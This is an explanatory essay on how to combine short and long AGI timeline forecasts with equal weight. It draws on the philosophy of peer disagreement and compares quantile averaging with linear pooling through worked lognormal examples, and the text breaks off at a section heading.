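# Combining short and long AGI timeline forecasts with equal weight

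## What does it mean to give a rival timeline forecast equal weight?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work people can do, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will exist. Forecasters define AGI somewhat differently, which explains part of the spread between their dates. But people who mean nearly the same thing and have read much the same evidence can still differ by decades. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a median date of 2030, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under this kind of uncertainty. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives.

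Someone who respects both forecasts and has no reason to trust one over the other might give them equal weight. What that means isn't obvious, because each forecast is a probability distribution over possible dates, and there are several ways to average two distributions.

### What a timeline forecast contains

A full forecast, or AGI timeline distribution, spreads probability across all possible arrival dates and may include some probability that AGI never arrives. There are two common ways to draw it. The first is the cumulative probability, $F(t)$, which is the chance that AGI arrives by date $t$. This curve starts near zero, climbs over time and never falls. The second is the density, $f(t)$, which is the slope of the first curve and measures how much probability per year the forecaster places around a date. The area under the density between the start of 2030 and the start of 2035 is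 the chance that AGI arrives in those five years.

The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date with 10% cumulative probability to the date with 90%, so the forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives outside it. The median and the ends of the interval can be far from the peak of the density. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Forethought describes, the peak is in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AGI arrives by then, so his median is later. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

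That last figure shows how two forecasts with very different medians can still overlap. A median marks the halfway point of a forecast but doesn't measure how far the probability spreads on either side. A forecaster with a median of 2031 and one with a median of 2052 may both think 2038 quite possible, though they disagree about how likely it is.

### The equal weight view

Philosophers have written about what to do when someone whose judgement is as good as yours reaches a different answer. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that you should give the other person's conclusion the same weight as your own. He begins with two friends who watch a horse race. Each regards the other as an equally good judge of close finishes. One becomes confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did.

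When the two friends disagree, the first should think it 50% likely that she is right. If it were reasonable for her to be 70% sure each time, then over a long series of races, without learning any of the results, she would become nearly certain that she had the better record. She would then conclude that she was the better judge, having only noted the disagreements and scored most of them in her own favour. Elga calls this absurd, and it is absurd even if she really has judged the races better.

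Elga argues that when you discover a disagreement, your probability of being right should match the probability you would have given before you worked through the question and heard the other answer, adjusted for anything you have since learned about the circumstances. If you know that your friend cannot think straight in hot weather, and the day was hot, you may favour yourself. The rule gives 50% only when the other person is your peer, which for Elga means someone you would expect to be mistaken exactly as often as you in cases where the two of you disagree.

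Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives an example closer to forecasting. Two meteorologists with equally good track records study the same data, and one arrives at a 55% chance of rain tomorrow while the other arrives at 45%. Before they began, both would have said that a split like this was as likely to come from one's error as from the other's. Doing the work gives neither a reason to change that assessment, so each should move toward the other's forecast. As for how far, Christensen says only that equals should "come close to 'splitting the difference'". He reasons that if a colleague were very slightly more reliable than you, you should end up slightly closer to her opinion than to your old one, so it would be odd if equal reliability left you much closer to your own.

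Thomas Kelly, whose work both papers discuss, disagrees. He holds that the person who read the evidence correctly may keep their original view. Christensen answers with the example of a diner who does a sum in his head and then learns that seventeen expert calculators at the table all got a different figure. The diner would be irrational to keep his full confidence, even if his sum happened to be right, because he could not tell from his own perspective that he was the one who was right.

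Another objection is that equal weight would leave people with no opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that people in real disputes seldom count their opponents as peers, because they also disagree about many related questions. This concedes that the view seldom requires equal weight in such disputes. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about souls and rights, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about those too. Timeline disputes are plausibly similar. Someone who expects AGI in a few years and someone who expects it in a few decades probably also disagree about what current systems understand, or how fast companies can build computing capacity, and each can treat those disagreements as a reason not to count the other as a peer.

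We have to assume that two forecasters are peers, because no method of combining their forecasts can establish this. The assumption is that both are equally reliable, both know it, and neither has special information about which of them made a mistake this time. Under this assumption, each adopts equal-weight conciliation, which means giving the other's forecast the same weight as her own. Working out what follows from the assumption is separate from deciding whether to accept it.

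### Equal weight does not pick a formula

Neither philosopher gives a practical method for combining forecasts. Christensen says he won't try to specify how far to move in each case. Elga says his view does not, in general, mean averaging your probabilities with your advisor's, since you might count her as a peer on some questions and not on others. Taken literally, his rule also requires an opinion, formed before thinking about AI at all, on how likely AGI is by some date given that one good forecaster will say 60% and another will say 5%. Few people have such an opinion, so they use an average instead.

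Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, addressed this gap by checking several exact readings of "equal weight" against basic rules of probability. A small example shows a problem with the obvious reading, the straight average. Two peers assign probabilities to two claims, $p$ and $q$. For the four cases (both true, only $p$, only $q$, neither), the first peer's probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the second's are 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. The averages are 32.5% for the first case and 22.5% for each of the others.

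Now both peers learn that $p$ is true. If they have already averaged, their shared probability for $q$ becomes $0.325/0.55$, or about 59%. If they update separately before averaging, the first peer goes to 33% and the second to 69%, which average to 51%. The result therefore depends on whether they average or update first. Averaging also reverses how they think $p$ affects $q$. Both peers originally thought that $p$ made $q$ less likely, but after averaging they agree that it makes $q$ more likely.

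This is more than a technicality for timelines, since forecasters learn something like $p$ every New Year's Day: AGI has not arrived yet.

Jehle and Fitelson avoid this problem by requiring only an approximate average. In the example, the compromise must differ from the exact midpoint by at least 1/16, about six percentage points, on at least one claim. "Equal" could then mean that the peers finish with identical probabilities or that they move equally far. Jehle and Fitelson show that a defender of equal weight cannot always have both, and they decline to say which matters more.

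McCutcheon (2019), in *What the "Equal Weight View" is*, criticizes their argument and proposes a different equal-weight response, but he does not defend simple difference-splitting as a general rule either. He cites an older theorem by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showing that peers who split the difference are, except in trivial cases, prone to incoherence over time, though he allows that proper Bayesian updating comes close to difference-splitting in special situations. Someone who fully accepts equal weight therefore still has to choose a formula.

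### Two pairs of forecasts

We can compare formulas using two hypothetical forecasters who mean the same thing by AGI and count the waiting time from 1 January 2027. The short-timeline forecaster's median wait is 4 years (the start of 2031), and the long-timeline forecaster's is 25 years (the start of 2052).

Each forecast is lognormal. In plain words, the forecaster's uncertainty is even-handed about ratios and not about years: a wait of less than half the median is exactly as likely as a wait of more than double it. If you take the logarithm of the waiting time, the result follows the ordinary bell curve. For a median $m$ and a log standard deviation $\sigma$, the cumulative probability after $t$ years is

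$$F(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The number $\sigma$ controls the spread. With $\sigma = 1$, about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median in either direction; with $\sigma = 0.5$ the factor is 1.65. The density climbs quickly to an early peak and then trails off slowly to the right, which is roughly the shape of the published forecasts that Forethought collects.

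The broad pair consists of these two forecasters with $\sigma = 1$. The confident pair has the same medians but $\sigma = 0.5$. In the broad pair, each forecaster's 80% interval runs from the median divided by 3.60 to the median multiplied by 3.60. In the confident pair, the factor is 1.90.

| Forecast | Median wait | 80% interval, in years | 80% interval, in dates | Chance of AGI by the start of 2032 |
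|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pair, short | 4 years | 1.1 to 14.4 | early 2028 to mid-2041 | 59% |
| Broad pair, long | 25 years | 6.9 to 90 | late 2033 to early 2117 | 5% |
| Confident pair, short | 4 years | 2.1 to 7.6 | early 2029 to mid-2034 | 67% |
| Confident pair, long | 25 years | 13.2 to 47.4 | early 2040 to mid-2074 | 0.06% |

The two forecasters in the broad pair really disagree, but neither would be astonished to be wrong. Their 80% intervals overlap from late 2033 to mid-2041, and 36% of each forecaster's probability lies in the region under both density curves. The short-timeline forecaster gives a 3.3% chance that AGI comes after the long-timeline forecaster's median, and the long-timeline forecaster gives the same chance that it comes before the short-timeline forecaster's median.

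The confident pair's intervals are more than five years apart. The shared region falls to 7%, and each forecaster gives a probability of roughly 1 in 8,000 that AGI arrives on the far side of the other's median. At least one of them is badly wrong about something. But the medians are the same as before, so anyone who looked only at those would miss the difference between the two disputes.

The pairs are stylised examples loosely based on the published medians near 2030 and 2050, not anyone's actual forecasts. Real distributions are less smooth than a lognormal, and many assign some probability to AGI never arriving, which these do not.

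### What could be averaged

One option is to average dates, by taking the midpoint between the two medians or between the dates at which the forecasters reach each level of cumulative probability. Another of Christensen's restaurant examples gives some reason to doubt this method. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their share of a bill as \$43 and \$45, and he thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out that this means splitting the difference between their degrees of confidence, not believing that the share is \$44.

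A date halfway between two medians looks a lot like the \$44 guess for the bill. But the same encyclopedia article also compares disagreeing people to two equally reliable thermometers, one reading 72 and the other 75. A guess in between seems sensible there because each thermometer might be off by a degree or two. Whether timelines are more like the bill or the thermometers depends on why the forecasters differ. A date in the middle is a reasonable guess if each has made many small errors of judgement, but it may be especially unlikely if one of them is right about how AI progress works and the other is wrong.

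The other options average the forecasters' probabilities instead of their dates. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling averages their logarithms, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean, and then rescales the results so they add up to one. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes these two as by far the most studied pooling methods. For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling is the same as averaging log-odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. If one forecaster gives an outcome 40% and the other gives it 10%, and each has a weight of one half, the ordinary average is 25% and the geometric mean, before rescaling, is 20%.

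## What happens if only the dates are averaged?

Averaging dates requires only the two medians. The forecasters' median waits are 4 and 25 years, so the midpoint is 14.5 years, or mid-2041. This seems to be the plain meaning of "splitting the difference", though the phrase fits other midpoints equally well.

### Three midpoints

A wait of 14.5 years is halfway between the medians in years, but proportionally it is closer to the longer one. It is 3.6 times the shorter median, while the longer median is only 1.7 times 14.5. The midpoint in ratios is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{4 \times 25} = 10$ years, which differs from each median by a factor of 2.5. This puts the compromise at the end of 2036.

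We can also average speeds. Suppose AGI requires a fixed amount of further progress, and each forecaster expects that progress to be steady. The short-timeline forecaster then expects 25% of the required progress each year, and the long-timeline forecaster expects 4%. The average is 14.5% a year (this matches the average wait of 14.5 years only because 4 times 25 is 100). At that speed the wait is $1/0.145$, or about 6.9 years, which ends in late 2033.

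So three equal-weight averages of the same two medians give dates that span more than seven years. Whenever the two waits differ, averaging speeds gives the earliest of the three dates and averaging years gives the latest.

The scale determines how much a very long wait affects the average. If the long-timeline forecaster's median doubled to 50 years, the average in years would rise from 14.5 to 27, and the geometric mean from 10 to about 14.1. The average based on speeds would barely change, from 6.9 to 7.4 years, because 4% a year and 2% a year are both slow compared with 25%.

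The right scale depends on what the forecasters disagree about. If they agree on how much work remains but not on how fast it will go, averaging speeds makes sense. If each has multiplied several uncertain factors, their errors are probably proportional, which favours the geometric mean. The ordinary average suits errors of a fixed number of years, such as a delay that only one forecaster included.

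The ordinary average does have one practical advantage: it doesn't depend on when the clock starts. Counting from the start of 2020 instead of 2027 makes the median waits 11 and 32 years. Their ordinary average still gives a date of mid-2041, but their geometric mean is now 18.8 years, which gives late 2038 instead of the end of 2036.

### From two medians to two distributions

A single date leaves out most of a forecast. Quantile averaging extends the ordinary average of dates to the whole distribution. Choose a cumulative probability, such as 10%. Find the date at which each forecaster reaches it, and average the two dates. Then repeat for every other probability from 0 to 100%. If $Q_1(u)$ and $Q_2(u)$ are the waits at which the forecasters reach cumulative probability $u$, the compromise is

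$$\bar{Q}(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,Q_1(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Q_2(u).$$

For the broad pair, five of these levels look like this:

| Cumulative probability | Short-timeline wait, in years | Long-timeline wait, in years | Average, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| 75% | 7.9 | 49.1 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 14.4 | 90.1 | 52.2 |

On a graph of the two cumulative curves, the compromise is the curve halfway between them, measured horizontally. Its median is in mid-2041, and its 80% interval runs from early 2031 to early 2079.

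Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, trace quantile averaging to a 1912 work by a biologist named Vincent, and some of the literature still calls it Vincentization. They also note its best-known property, that it preserves shape. If the forecasts differ only in where they are centred and how far they are stretched, their quantile average has the same shape. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give an example with two bell curves for the number of cases in an epidemic, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Their quantile average is a bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5.

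The same thing happens with the broad pair. A lognormal forecast with median $m$ reaches cumulative probability $u$ after $m\,e^{\sigma z_u}$ years, where $z_u$ is the matching point on the standard bell curve. Both forecasters have $\sigma = 1$, so

$$\bar{Q}(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(4\,e^{z_u} + 25\,e^{z_u}\right) = 14.5\,e^{z_u}.$$

The quantile average is another lognormal with $\sigma = 1$. Its peak is about 5.3 years out, between the short-timeline forecaster's peak at 1.5 years and the long-timeline forecaster's at 9.2. It has only one peak, however far apart the two medians are. If the two lognormals had different values of $\sigma$, the result would no longer be exactly lognormal, but it would still have one peak. Other pairs of single-peaked forecasts can produce a quantile average with more than one peak if their shapes are very different.

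The result still depends on the choice of scale. Averaging the logarithms of the waits at each level, rather than the waits themselves, gives a lognormal with a median of 10 years and an 80% interval of 2.8 to 36 years. Averaging speeds gives a median of 6.9 years and an 80% interval of 1.9 to 25 years.

Scale matters even more when a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive. Suppose the long-timeline forecaster gave "never" a 20% chance and the short-timeline forecaster gave it none. Above the 80% level, the long-timeline forecaster's wait is infinite. The average of an infinite wait and a finite one is infinite, so the compromise would give "never" the full 20%. On the scale of speeds, never arriving means a speed of zero. The average of zero and a positive speed is positive, so the compromise would give "never" no chance. Neither result looks much like equal weight, because each matches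 one forecaster's probability of "never" and ignores the other's.

### Where the disagreement goes

Two other forecasters with medians of 14 and 15 years, each with $\sigma = 1$, almost agree. Their quantile average is a lognormal with a median of 14.5 years and $\sigma = 1$, the same as the compromise for the broad pair. Medians of 1 and 28 years, again with $\sigma = 1$, would also give this result. A reader who saw only the combined forecast couldn't tell whether the forecasters had nearly agreed or had differed by decades.

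Cooke (2022) proves a general version of this in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. If you shift one forecast ten years later without changing its shape, the quantile average moves five years later and its variance stays the same. The compromise for the broad pair is wide in years only because the long-timeline forecast is wide, and the distance between the two forecasts does not widen it.

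Cooke compares this with the linear pool, the ordinary average of probabilities. For two forecasts with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the linear pool's variance is

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{4}.$$

The second term measures the disagreement. The variance of the quantile average omits this term and is never larger than the first term. For the confident pair, the quantile average has a standard deviation of 8.8 years, compared with 16.1 for the linear pool.

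For the confident pair, averaging the dates makes an outcome that both forecasters consider unlikely look fairly likely. The quantile average has an 80% interval from mid-2034 to mid-2054. The short-timeline forecaster was 90% sure that AGI would arrive by mid-2034, but the quantile average gives that about a 10% chance. The forecasters' own 80% intervals are separated by a gap from mid-2034 to early 2040. Each forecaster gives AGI a 9% chance of arriving in that gap, while the quantile average gives it 33%.

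Cooke explains that, at each quantile level, the density of the quantile average is the harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities at that level. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The quantile average therefore usually has very little probability in the tails and more in the middle.

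### The case for a narrower compromise

Supporters of quantile averaging see this narrowness as an advantage. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that linear pooling tends to spread probability out. A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, and mixing two different calibrated forecasts produces one that is not calibrated. If both forecasters already express the right amount of uncertainty, adding their disagreement may count some uncertainty twice.

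Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the two methods in theory and on real forecasts. They show that both give the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. (The medians can still differ when the forecasts are lopsided, as timelines are.) They tested both methods on probability forecasts of inflation and GDP growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular survey of economists. Quantile averaging did better when the averaged probabilities were underconfident, as you'd expect from a method that narrows the forecast. It also did better when they were overconfident, which is more surprising because narrowing an overconfident forecast ought to make it worse. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that the shape of the quantile average can still make it the better forecast.

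*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work, reports a later result in the same direction. Busetti found in 2017 that quantile averaging beat both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. For example, if one forecaster's dates are consistently too early and the other's are consistently too late, averaging them cancels some of the error.

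The method is also convenient when forecasters publish only a 10% date, a median and a 90% date. It needs only those three dates, whereas pooling probabilities requires someone to guess the rest of each forecaster's probability curve.

How much of this applies to AGI timelines depends on whether they are more like the thermometers or the restaurant bill. Howerton and colleagues draw a similar distinction, arguing that quantile averaging suits forecasts that are noisy estimates of one underlying distribution, while linear pooling suits forecasts that describe different possible futures. They tested this by simulating an outbreak in a population of 1,000 people. The four models used different assumptions about how easily the disease spread and, in one version of the test, about whether immunity faded.

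Fading immunity hardly affected the height of the outbreak's peak, and the models differed mainly in their estimates of how easily the disease spread. Quantile averaging scored better on 54% of the simulated outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates. Fading immunity had a large effect on total cases. The outbreak could die out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases, or persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000. When two models assumed fading immunity and two did not, the quantile average's probability distribution had a peak at 1,000 to 1,500 cases, between the two outcomes. Linear pooling scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes for total cases.

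Economists' forecasts of growth over the next year or so are probably like the models that differed only in the rate of spread they assumed. A dispute about whether current methods can reach AGI at all looks more like the dispute about immunity.

### Cooke's 49 studies

Cooke tested quantile averaging on a Delft University of Technology database of 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. The studies included 580 questions with known answers, so Cooke could check whether those answers fell inside the stated ranges about as often as they should.

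He ran a statistical test of whether the probabilities were accurate under three ways of combining the experts: quantile averaging, an equal-weight linear pool, and a pool that gave more weight to experts who had done well on the questions with known answers. At the usual 5% threshold, quantile averaging failed in 28 of the 49 studies, the equal-weight pool in 2 and the performance-weighted pool in 3. In 15 studies quantile averaging failed even at the 0.1% threshold, which means that accurate probabilities would produce such a large mismatch less than once in a thousand times.

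Quantile averaging did give more specific answers, with an average informativeness score of 1.03 against 0.49 for the equal-weight pool. Cooke also multiplies accuracy by informativeness to get a combined score, on which the two methods are almost equal, averaging 0.14 and 0.15. This result is less unfavorable to quantile averaging than the count of failures, but much of its average comes from a handful of studies in which it did very well. In most of the others it scored close to zero.

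Cooke's results for single best guesses are worse still. The error in the average of the experts' medians was, on average, 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of the equal-weight pool. A few very large errors must explain most of this gap, because the geometric mean of the errors, which dampens extreme values, was 0.63 against 0.43. This is probably the problem of scale again, because when experts differ by factors of thousands, the largest number dominates an ordinary average. The two AGI medians differ by a factor of only about six, so the danger is smaller, but adding a forecaster with a median several centuries away would increase it.

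Cooke found no reliable way to tell in advance when quantile averaging will fail. He compares two studies, IQearn and puig-oil, in which some of the experts' ranges did not overlap at all. The experts were about equally informative in both studies, but quantile averaging passed the accuracy test comfortably in IQearn and failed it badly in puig-oil. The results differed because of where the true answers fell relative to the experts' ranges, which nobody could have known beforehand.

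Neither body of evidence covers forecasts made anywhere near decades ahead, but epidemic forecasting does allow a comparison between shorter and longer horizons. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that no method is best in every case. For short-range COVID-19 forecasts, forecasters used a version of quantile averaging that takes the median date or value instead of the mean. For longer-range forecasts, a linear pool with its outermost values trimmed did best, because the individual models were more overconfident at that range.

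Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. Suppose experts have estimated how widely a pollutant will have spread 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and you need an estimate for 15. Both the estimate and its uncertainty should lie between those for the other two distances. Quantile averaging can produce this result, but linear pooling may not. The equivalent for timelines would be to use one forecaster's dates for an easy milestone and a hard one to estimate a date for a milestone of middling difficulty. But the two forecasters in the broad pair are giving different dates for the same milestone, so their disagreement is uncertainty about when it will arrive, and quantile averaging leaves that uncertainty out.

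## What does averaging the probabilities produce?

Quantile averaging fixes a probability and averages the dates. The linear pool fixes a date and averages the probabilities. With equal weights, the cumulative probability and the density of the compromise are

$$\bar F(t) = \tfrac12 F_1(t) + \tfrac12 F_2(t), \qquad \bar f(t) = \tfrac12 f_1(t) + \tfrac12 f_2(t).$$

On a graph of the two cumulative curves, the compromise is again the curve halfway between them, but now measured vertically. Averaging the cumulative probabilities gives the same forecast as averaging the densities, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. Gneiting and Ranjan note that non-linear pooling formulas, by contrast, change form when you switch from cumulative probabilities to densities.

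The forecasters in the broad pair give a 59% and a 5% chance of AGI by the start of 2032, so the pool gives 32%. If one forecaster gives "never" 20% and the other gives it 0%, the pool gives it 10%. The pool gives a 9% chance that AGI arrives in the gap between the confident pair's 80% intervals. Each forecaster also gives 9%, while the quantile average gives 33%.

You can read the linear pool as a coin toss over which forecaster is right. If a fair coin decides whether we draw an arrival date from the short-timeline or the long-timeline forecast, the chance that the date falls before $t$ is exactly $\bar F(t)$. Every date comes from one forecast or the other, as in the restaurant bill example.

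### Where the extra width comes from

The coin toss also explains the linear pool's variance. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of the waiting time, since each forecast in the two pairs is an ordinary bell curve on that scale. Call the logarithm $X$, the mean of whichever forecast the coin picks $M$, and the overall mean $\bar\mu$. Then

$$X - \bar\mu = (X - M) + (M - \bar\mu).$$

The first part is the uncertainty left once you know which forecaster is right, and the second comes from not knowing which one is. When we square both sides and average, the cross term vanishes because $X$ averages to $M$ whichever way the coin lands. This gives the variance formula in Cooke's comparison, which is the average variance within the forecasts plus the variance between their means, $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2/4$. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* presents the general result as a Pythagorean theorem,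 with the two parts as the perpendicular sides of a right triangle.

On the log scale, the broad pair's means are $\ln 4$ and $\ln 25$. The gap of 1.83 between them adds 0.84 to the variance, which becomes $1 + 0.84 = 1.84$, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.36. The same gap raises the confident pair's variance to $0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09$ and roughly doubles its standard deviation, from 0.5 to 1.04. Disagreement between the forecasts accounts for 46% of the variance in the broad pair and 77% in the confident pair.

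| Linear pool of | Median wait | 80% interval, in years | 80% interval, in dates | Chance of AGI by the start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pair | 10 years | 1.7 to 59 | late 2028 to late 2085 | 32% |
| Confident pair | 10 years | 2.6 to 38 | mid-2029 to early 2065 | 34% |

Averaging the logarithms of the dates also gave the broad pair a median of 10 years, but with an 80% interval of only 2.8 to 36 years, which is narrower at both ends than the linear pool's. The ends of the linear pool's interval differ by a factor of about 35, compared with 13 for each forecaster's, but it covers 57 years, compared with 83 for the long-timeline forecaster's. The linear pool's extra width can be a drawback, because pooling forecasts that were already calibrated tends to make the result underconfident.

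The pooled median matches the geometric mean of 4 and 25 only because the forecasters in each pair are equally confident. At the pooled median, one forecaster's cumulative probability must be as far above 50% as the other's is below it. A narrower forecast's cumulative probability moves away from 50% faster, so the pooled median is closer to that forecast's median. If the short-timeline forecaster had $\sigma = 0.5$ and the long-timeline forecaster had $\sigma = 1$, the pooled median would be 7.4 years rather than 10. Equal weights can therefore give the more confident forecaster more influence over the pooled median.

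### When two forecasts make two peaks

An equal mixture of two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $-a$ and $+a$, is symmetric, so its slope at the midpoint is zero and the midpoint must be either a peak or a trough. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Model* (2016) calculates the second derivative there, which has the same sign as $a^2 - 1$. If $a$ is greater than 1, the curve bends upward at the midpoint and has a peak on each side. So an equal mixture of two normal curves of the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

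Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, extend the rule to unequal weights. If the centres are two standard deviations apart or less, no choice of weights gives a second peak. If they are further apart, a range of weights gives two peaks, but a curve with a small enough weight forms only a bump on the side of the other. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) gives an example with centres three standard deviations apart, where the second peak appears once the smaller weight reaches about 20%. By Ray and Lindsay's formula, if one curve is twice as wide as the other, the centres must be more than 2.4 of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart for a second peak to be possible.

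Averaging two forecasts can produce a single peak. *A convergence and asymptotic analysis of the generalized symmetric FastICA algorithm* (2014), a signal-processing paper, gives a recipe for mixing two normal curves to get a variance of 1 and describes the result as having two modes, at the centres of the curves. But with centres at $-0.6$ and $+0.6$, the recipe gives each curve a variance of 0.64. The centres are then only 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the mixture has a single peak at zero.

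For lognormal forecasts with the same $\sigma$, the average has two peaks on the log scale only if the ratio of the medians exceeds $e^{2\sigma}$, which is about 7.4 for $\sigma = 1$ and 2.7 for $\sigma = 0.5$. In both pairs, the medians differ by a factor of 6.25. On the log scale, the broad pair therefore has one flat-topped peak at 10 years, while the confident pair has peaks close to 4 and 25 years with a trough at 10.

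People plan in years, though, so calendar time needs a separate check. Converting a density per unit of log time into a density per year means dividing by $t$, which raises the early part of the curve relative to the late part. For two lognormals with the same $\sigma$, dividing by $t$ shifts both bell curves left by $\sigma^2$ and multiplies each by a factor proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is its median. The distance between the centres stays the same, but the weights change from 50% each to 86% and 14%, a ratio of 25 to 4.

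The broad pair's centres are 1.83 standard deviations apart, so no choice of weights can produce a second peak. In calendar time, the combined density peaks at 8.5% per year about 1.6 years out, then declines gradually to 2.6% per year at 10 years and 1.2% at 20. The long-timeline forecast supplies most of the density after the tenth year, but not enough to make the combined density rise again.

The confident pair's centres are 3.67 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a second peak needs a weight of only about 4%, well below the 14% here. The density peaks at 11% per year about 3 years out, falls to 1.4% at about 11 years, then rises to a second peak of 1.8% at about 19 years. The second peak is low and broad because the long-timeline forecast spreads its half of the total probability over several decades.

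In calendar time, the averaged curve can have a single peak even when the forecasters disagree by a very large amount. For the broad pair, the log-scale curve would have two peaks if the longer median were just over 30 years instead of 25, but for the calendar-time curve to have two, the longer median would have to be almost 200 years. A single peak is therefore weak evidence about whether the forecasters agree. Ray and Lindsay make the same point about data, where a one-peaked mixture might come from two distinct groups or from one group with an unusually shaped distribution.

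Curves of other shapes need different tests for two peaks. *A multifactor regime-switching model for inter-trade durations in the limit order market* (2019) models the waiting time between trades as a mixture of two inverse Gaussian curves, which are lopsided much like lognormals. Its test for two peaks has one condition on how the curves behave between their separate peaks and another on the weights. The shapes of published AGI forecasts follow no single formula, so checking for two peaks requires averaging the forecasts and inspecting the result.

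### A median in a trough

The confident pair's pooled median of 10 years is close to the bottom of the trough. The pooled forecast gives only a 6% chance that AGI arrives within two years of that point. The median is correct, but it's a poor guess at when AGI will arrive, and a small change in the weights would move it a lot.

| Weight on short / long | Median, broad pair | Median, confident pair | Chance by the start of 2032, broad pair | Chance by the start of 2032, confident pair |
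|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 12.7 years | 15.5 years | 27% | 27% |
| 50 / 50 | 10 years | 10 years | 32% | 34% |
| 60 / 40 | 7.9 years | 6.5 years | 37% | 40% |

Moving from 50/50 to 60/40 in favour of the short-timeline forecaster brings the confident pair's median forward from the end of 2036 to mid-2033. The broad pair's median moves to late 2034. To see why the two differ, suppose you shift a small amount of weight $\Delta w$ toward the short-timeline forecast. That raises the pooled cumulative probability at the old median by $\Delta w\,(F_1 - F_2)$. The median has to move earlier until it has given back the same amount of probability, so its shift is approximately

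$$\frac{F_1(t) - F_2(t)}{\bar f(t)}\,\Delta w.$$

In a trough, $\bar f$ is small, so a change in the weights moves the median a long way. The numerator is also large for the confident pair, because one forecaster gives AGI a 97% chance of arriving within 10 years and the other gives it 3%. Starting from equal weights, shifting one percentage point of weight moves the median by more than seven months for the confident pair and by about three months for the broad pair.

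Nobody can judge two forecasters' reliability precisely enough to choose between weights of 50/50 and 55/45. The pool's other properties depend on the weights much less than its median does. Going from 50/50 to 60/40 changes the chance of AGI by the start of 2032 by five to seven percentage points. It hardly affects the log-scale variance, because the factor multiplying $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$, $w(1-w)$, falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. For forecasts as far apart as the confident pair's, a few cumulative probabilities summarize the pool better than the median does.

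### Pooling years and adding them up

To find the chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2034, you could pool the two forecasters' probabilities for each year and add the five results, or add each forecaster's five probabilities and pool the two totals. The linear pool gives the same answer both ways, since a sum of averages is the average of the sums. Statisticians call this the marginalisation property. It holds because the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the forecasters give that outcome.

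This might look too obvious to need a name, but other plausible averages lack the property. Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives an example with three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Imagine that they are AGI before 2035, AGI between 2035 and 2050, and AGI later than that or never. Three experts give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
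| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The linear pool gives each event a probability of one third, as any method should if it treats the experts alike and the events alike. Mennen compares it with averaging log-odds separately for each event. The experts' odds on A are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3, with a geometric mean of about 1:2.1, or 32.5%. B and C get the same probability, so the three add up to 97.5%. The same method gives "A or B" a probability of 67.5%, but the separate probabilities of A and B add up to 65%.

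One commenter replied that you can rescale the three numbers to total one. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions the experts were asked. It would be 32.5% if they were asked only about A and 33.3% if they were also asked about B and C, even though no expert had learned anything new. With these rescaled averages, adding the extra questions can only raise the probability, so you could predict the change in advance, and a sound forecast shouldn't change predictably.

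### If exactly one forecaster is right

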